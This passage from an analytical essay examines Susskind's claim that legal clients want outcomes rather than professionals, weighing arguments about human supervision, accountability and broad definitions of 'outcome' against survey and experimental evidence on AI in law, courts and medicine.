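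He therefore proposes training a group of experts partly without AI. He accepts that the number of lawyers needed for the same amount of work may fall sharply, so he and Susskind could agree that most of today's legal jobs will go. He is also willing to experiment in the courts. Parties might agree to let AI decide some kinds of dispute, since European human rights law already lets people waive parts of the right to a fair trial if they do so freely and know what they are giving up. AI might also make the first decision in planning or welfare cases, with a human court available to review it. He regards serious criminal cases as very different.

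It isn't clear who would pay for the training. A firm could spend ten years developing an expert and then lose her to a rival that had spent nothing on training and could offer a higher salary. Sales concedes that his proposal may be "economically uncomfortable", and regulators might have to impose it.

Susskind's stronger objection is that human supervision may eventually make results worse. Suppose a system makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A supervising lawyer catches 20 of them but wrongly changes 10 correct answers, so 30 mistakes remain and she has helped. Later the system improves and makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. She catches 5 but again wrongly changes 10 correct answers, leaving 15 mistakes, so clients would do better without her. The same seems to have happened with human partners in chess.

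Better training would postpone that point, because a more skilled supervisor catches more mistakes and introduces fewer. Sales's proposal is therefore sensible as long as supervisors help, but nobody seems to know how long that will be. According to Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026), neither the solicitors' nor the barristers' regulator offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI is effective.

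### Can a machine owe a duty?

A supervisor who never improved the work might still be useful as someone to hold responsible. The futurologist Rocky Scopelliti makes this case in Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026). A lawyer can explain a judgement, defend it, reconsider it and face discipline for getting it wrong, and Scopelliti argues that an AI system can't meaningfully do any of this.

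He also sees how responsibility could become a formality. A lawyer who receives a long AI-written analysis can work through the reasoning herself and lose much of the time the AI saved, or she can sign something she hasn't thought through. He expects signing to become more tempting as systems improve, because people tend to trust what is usually right.

English regulation currently holds people responsible for legal work, even when they use AI. Garfield's software takes a step only when the client approves it, and named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces and for anything that goes wrong, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The firm must also carry insurance. In August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), to everyone it regulates. It had received 42 reports of possible misuse in the year to July, according to Solicitors Journal's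 *SRA cautions on AI use in law*, and it insists that individuals remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

Much of accountability is itself an outcome that clients want. A client who loses money through bad advice wants compensation, and an insurer can pay that. She may also want the culprit to face consequences. Susskind can reply that even if a machine can't owe her a duty, the company that sells it can, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. Legislators could make such companies liable and require them to put the client's interests first. Scopelliti is probably right about machines, but that doesn't show that the responsible party has to be a lawyer.

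A lawyer's personal stake may still make a difference. A solicitor who could lose her career has a strong reason to be careful, whereas a company may treat the occasional payout as a cost of doing business. This matters particularly for credence goods, because a client who can't judge the advice can at least know that her adviser has something to lose. An outcome thinker can accept this too, but ask whether heavy fines would make a company equally careful.

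Besides compensation and careful work, some clients may want a particular person to have thought about their case and to answer to them for it. *Trust Me*, an article on legal ethics, argues that the value of lawyers lies in responsibility, meaningful advice and ethical persuasion. It also argues that such work helps lawyers grow and thrive. That may be a good reason to become a lawyer, but by Susskind's standard it isn't a reason for clients to pay for one.

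Clients also care about how firms treat them. In *How Lawyers Can Add Value in the Age of AI*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, law professor Michele DeStefano draws on 50 interviews with corporate lawyers, executives and others. One client said that if every firm has the same tools, she chooses "based on the attention to the customer". DeStefano concludes that how clients are treated will distinguish firms once AI has made their legal work equally good. But this client's favourite firm also used AI, and she believed it had a profile of each client, "trained to our needs", so some of the attention she valued may have come from software. She was also comparing law firms with each other rather than with a machine.

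### If everything is an outcome

Susskind could answer many of these objections by counting whatever clients value as an outcome. Rose reported that when Susskind's 2018 essay appeared, the legal academic John Flood replied that trusted advisers in a way "don't deliver outcomes" but offer views, make connections and produce unexpected ideas. Susskind could say that a new way of seeing a problem is an outcome, as is feeling listened to or having a human being who answers for the advice. He had already moved towards this broader definition when he wrote that litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly".

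Defining outcomes this broadly is useful because it makes people say what they value about a professional, and then ask whether something else could provide it more cheaply. It also protects Susskind from critics, because they can no longer name anything clients want that his claim leaves out.

But the claim then becomes true by definition, because anything a client wants counts as an outcome. A client who pays extra for a human solicitor fits the claim as well as one who leaves her solicitor for a website. The claim also no longer supports replacing professionals with machines. If a client wants a human solicitor to have considered her case, no machine can deliver that outcome, however capable it becomes.

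Susskind describes his position as a kind of consequentialism, the view that results are what matter. Moral philosophers know well that a consequentialist can accommodate almost any duty, for example by counting a kept promise as a good result, but that the view then no longer rules much out.

Susskind's claim can tell us something about the future of work only if he defines "outcome" more narrowly. He could say that something counts as an outcome only if the client can describe it without mentioning who provides it or how. A paid debt or quick compensation for bad advice would count, but a hearing before a human judge or sympathy from someone who shares the client's grief would not. Under this definition, the claim that clients want outcomes, not professionals, could be false, and for some clients it surely is. To find out how many such clients there are, and how much they would give up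 to keep a human professional, we would have to look at what people do when they have a choice.

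## Evidence on the points where the two sides disagree

Susskind and his critics disagree partly about facts, such as how many people would give up a human professional and whether AI systems get people the outcomes they want. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on these points, mostly from surveys and hypothetical scenarios.

### Do people value the process apart from the result?

If people want a fair process only because it prevents mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per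 cent), and whether they offered safeguards such as an appeal to a human reviewer. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

People were 27.2 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human was involved in the decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent had about the same effect, at 28.5 points. An appeal added 15.6 points, an explanation 12.8, and an independent audit for bias 6.8.

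The appeal is the best test because its obvious purpose is to correct wrongful rejections. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal when the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent as when it wrongly rejects 10 per cent. Yet people valued the appeal about equally in both cases, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about three points.

This is evidence against the view that people want an appeal only to correct errors, but it doesn't prove that they value one for its own sake. The descriptions didn't say how well the appeal worked. People may have assumed that a company with a poor screening system would also run poor appeals, which could cancel out the greater need for them. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so nobody had to say whether they would want an appeal from a system that never made mistakes. The preference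 for a human may also be partly about results. An applicant with an unusual career could believe the stated error rate and still think a person would be more likely to see her merits.

The job seekers were also being judged rather than buying advice. The employer chooses and pays for the hiring system, so in Susskind's terms the employer is the client. A job seeker is more like a defendant than like someone who wants a will. The choices were also hypothetical, and choosing a human cost nothing, whereas a client who prefers a solicitor to a website may have to pay another £500.

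Experiments comparing human and algorithmic judges give Susskind more support. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans read a story about a man who was denied either a refund for a damaged $2,500 camera, bail before a trial, or a lighter sentence. Some read that a human had made the decision and others that an algorithm had, and the story described both as highly competent. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points.

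In that second experiment, giving John a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and making the reasoning easy to follow raised it by 0.30. Both helped an algorithm about as much as a human judge. Together they roughly equal the gap between the two, so an algorithm that held a hearing and gave reasoning people could follow would seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither. People's doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than the sense that John hadn't had his say. If those doubts cause the gap, a good enough record might eventually close it, as Susskind would expect. But the analysis of what explained the gap was exploratory, and the participants were rating somebody else's case.

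In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. In two experiments with 7,651 people, this removed the fairness gap even when the judge gave the case minimal scrutiny, though only partly among Black liberals. Many people may therefore want a human present but care little what the human does. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a token reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate.

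People in Britain seem harder to reassure. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes an experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues in which 1,186 people read about a tribunal that hears benefit appeals. When the judge worked without AI, 57.9 per cent agreed that the process ensured fairness, but only 21.7 per cent agreed when AI summarised the papers for the judge, who still made the decision. Yet a survey of 2,246 Kenyans found no significant difference in legitimacy between decisions that relied on a human law clerk's analysis and those that relied on an AI clerk's. The preference for human work may depend on how much people trust their existing courts.

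We would learn more from people's real choices than from any of these scenarios. An arbitration service could offer people with small disputes a decision by either an AI or a human arbitrator, publish equally good accuracy records for both, and charge different groups different amounts for the human. If many people believed the records and still paid a substantial sum for the human, they would be valuing the process itself.

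### Will clients do without the professional, and can they tell good advice from bad?

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 people in total, using legal problems about traffic, planning and property. In one problem, a neighbour who has repeatedly failed to get planning permission seems about to knock his house down "accidentally" with a rented digger. Participants read advice from a lawyer and from a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on it.

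Participants who didn't know who had written the advice were more willing to act on the model's. This was the result with 50 people in the first experiment and 78 in the second. Another 50 people in the first experiment knew the source and showed no significant preference. In the third experiment, 110 people tried to guess the source and were right 59 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

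Participants who knew the source didn't favour the lawyer's advice, which is evidence that most people don't strongly prefer lawyers. But a group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest preference, and reading a few paragraphs is different from having a solicitor's help through a divorce. The experiments also measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether acting on it would have turned out well. According to Sargeant, the model's advice seemed more complex and often more confident than the lawyer's, and participants may have mistaken this for quality.

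Clients could easily make that mistake, because much legal advice is a credence good, which they can't judge well even after receiving it. Experience doesn't teach them which advisers are good, so they have to rely on signs such as qualifications, reputation and a confident manner. Language models can produce confident prose with little effort, which makes a confident manner a less useful sign.

Some legal work is easier to judge. A business chasing an unpaid invoice knows whether the money has arrived, though perhaps not whether it could also have claimed interest. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, found that legal tasks vary greatly in how easily anyone can evaluate an AI system's work, depending on whether there is a clear correct answer and whether the evaluator can see the relevant information. Susskind's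 assumption that clients can recognise a good result is therefore much safer for debt collection than for advice on whether to settle.

Sargeant describes an American study in which Margaret Hagan asked 15 adults to use Bard, an early Google chatbot, to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, even though it invented cases and suggested organisations in the wrong area. The participants didn't notice these errors, although seven would have used the answers only as a starting point for their own research. Today's models are far more capable and probably make fewer such errors, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

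Clients may also get poor advice because they ask poor questions. Kuk and Harašta analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to a Czech legal chatbot and found that 70 per cent of the questions gave no facts about the person's situation. A tenant who asks whether her landlord can evict her, without mentioning that she has stopped paying rent, may get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to her. A solicitor would ask about the rent, but a chatbot can too if its designers make it, so the finding is an argument for better systems more than for lawyers.

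*Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39 per cent said they would consider asking AI a legal question instead of a solicitor. The most common reasons for using AI instead of a professional were speed, availability at any hour and price, each mentioned by about four in ten people. These are the advantages Susskind expects to matter. Another 21 per cent said they didn't want a professional to embarrass or judge them. For these people, the absence of a human is part of the attraction, so a preference about process can also favour AI.

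Nearly a quarter of those who had taken AI advice said that some of it was wrong and had caused a real problem, such as a financial loss or a health scare. That figure covers all advice, not just legal advice, and the report gives no matching figure for human professionals. It also includes only the mistakes people discovered. The true number could be considerably higher because advice is a credence good, which means buyers often can't judge its quality even after they receive it.

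People who wrongly drop a complaint about a service, for example, might never discover the mistake. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports on a survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. Of those who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, 54 per cent had used AI to help. Among people who used it to decide whether to complain, 47 per cent said it had influenced them not to, and 32 per cent said it had influenced them to go ahead. The Ombudsman doesn't know whether this led to fair outcomes. Some people probably avoided a pointless dispute, but others may have dropped a good complaint and still been grateful for the advice.

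Researchers could test whether clients recognise good advice by randomly assigning people with similar problems to a solicitor or an AI system. Experts would grade the advice without knowing its source, and researchers would record how each problem turned out over the next two years. If the clients' satisfaction matched the grades and the results, Susskind could reasonably trust clients to pick the better service.

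### Do AI systems deliver the outcome, and does anyone measure it?

An outcome thinker judges a system by its results, but few organisations adopting AI in the British justice system publish those results. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or close to that system. Of these, 27 were already in use and only seven had a public evaluation. She found no British study of what happened to people after AI helped to sort, advise on or decide their cases. Evaluators mostly asked staff how much time they had saved and whether they were satisfied with the output. Of the 48 British studies she reviewed, 31 focused mainly on efficiency and only six on how AI affected individuals or groups.

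Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with everyday problems, uses a tool called Caddy to draft answers for its advisers. Caddy's developers ran a randomised trial but have published only selected results, which cover the experience of the advisers but not of the people who came for help. The Home Office tested two AI tools for staff who decide asylum claims and found inaccuracies in about 9 per cent of cases. It didn't report how the applicants experienced the process, and it had too few cases to check whether the errors affected some groups more than others.

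The lack of evaluations doesn't show that the tools fail. A faster court is a benefit to someone who has waited a year for a hearing. It is also hard to say how much human lawyers improve results. Sargeant cites a study of 1,208 age discrimination decisions in which claimants with legal representation won 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.7 per cent for all claimants. The lawyers may have improved the results, or they may have taken the stronger cases.

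Bail and parole are easier to study, because researchers can check whether a released person came to court or committed another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found mixed results in comparisons of algorithms with human judges. Giving judges an algorithm's risk scores has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override the scores. The benefit of a good system can therefore be lost when it only advises a judge, which helps Susskind's case against keeping humans in charge. Most of these tools use older statistical formulas, though, so the results may not apply to current AI.

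Medicine offers a better model. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without AI. They did so without more false alarms.

The trial is strong evidence that AI can assist radiologists. It doesn't test whether AI can replace them, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. But interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, so a hospital might need fewer of them even without replacing the role. Susskind says patients want health, which the trial measured only indirectly. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance. Whether the women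 lived longer or better would be a more direct measure.

Researchers in London are running a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters, and expect results in spring 2027. A trial that compared such a chatbot with human advisers, and counted how many families still had a home a year later, would test Susskind's claim directly. To test it in mammography, researchers would need to add a group in which AI alone read the scans, and then follow the women's health.

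### Does the market switch when it may?

Garfield, the AI debt-recovery firm that the solicitors' regulator authorised in 2025, is the clearest English example of a client getting a legal result without a solicitor doing most of the work, although solicitors remain responsible for it. It is evidence of people switching only if its users previously paid solicitors for the same work. A builder who used to pay a solicitor to recover £2,000 debts and now uses Garfield has switched, but one who used to write such debts off has gained a service without any solicitor losing a client.

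Arbitration by AI could be a better test of Susskind's claim than online courts, because the parties to an arbitration agree on who will decide, whereas the state decides how a court hears a case. But customers often agree to arbitration in the small print before any dispute begins, as John Smith did when he bought his camera. The choice of an AI arbitrator might then reflect the retailer's preference, not the customer's. And if a human arbitrator had to approve each decision, the AI would be closer to assisting arbitrators than to replacing them.

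Most of the 45 tools in Sargeant's review are also forms of assistance. Developers designed 29 for judges, lawyers, advisers and other staff, and 16 for the public. The public tools mostly provide information or help with documents. Developers say that a person reviews the output of 17 tools and that nobody reviews the output of 10. It is unclear whether anyone reviews the output of the other 18. These figures are weak evidence of what clients would choose, because government bodies account for 22 of the tools and many officials and judges want humans to keep making the decisions.

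Members of the public can choose for themselves whether to use a general chatbot. In a national survey in late 2024, about 8 per cent of people had used one for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax. Seabrooke and colleagues found in another British survey that 45 per cent were likely to use one for legal advice in future. The figure was 58 per cent for tenancy problems, 39 per cent for divorce and 25 per cent for civil disputes. The lower figures may reflect hesitation when a problem is more complex or upsetting, or people may think they are unlikely to have a civil dispute.

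By April 2026, researchers had also identified at least 37 British cases in which people without lawyers used AI to prepare court documents. These were discovered because the documents cited cases that don't exist, so the count misses everyone whose AI-written documents were accurate. It also doesn't show that AI is replacing lawyers, since some of these people couldn't have afforded a lawyer anyway.

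People don't use a service just because it is free and available. In 2020 the Ministry of Justice tested a chatbot for separated parents arranging childcare. In 12 days it had 1,121 visitors, of whom 26 per cent started a conversation. Only 15 per cent of those, roughly 44 people, continued after the first exchange. Users found the chatbot too limited, and the ministry dropped it. This fits Susskind's prediction that people will switch only when a system is good enough, but the chatbot was much simpler than today's.

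The most useful figures would come from people who could afford a lawyer and used to hire one. Researchers could count how many of them paid a solicitor for simple wills or uncontested divorces before and after regulators allowed AI firms to offer the same service, and compare them with similar people in places that still forbid it. A sharp fall in the number hiring solicitors would be good evidence that AI firms were replacing them. If AI firms grew quickly while solicitors kept their clients, the AI firms' new customers would mostly be people who had previously gone without a solicitor.
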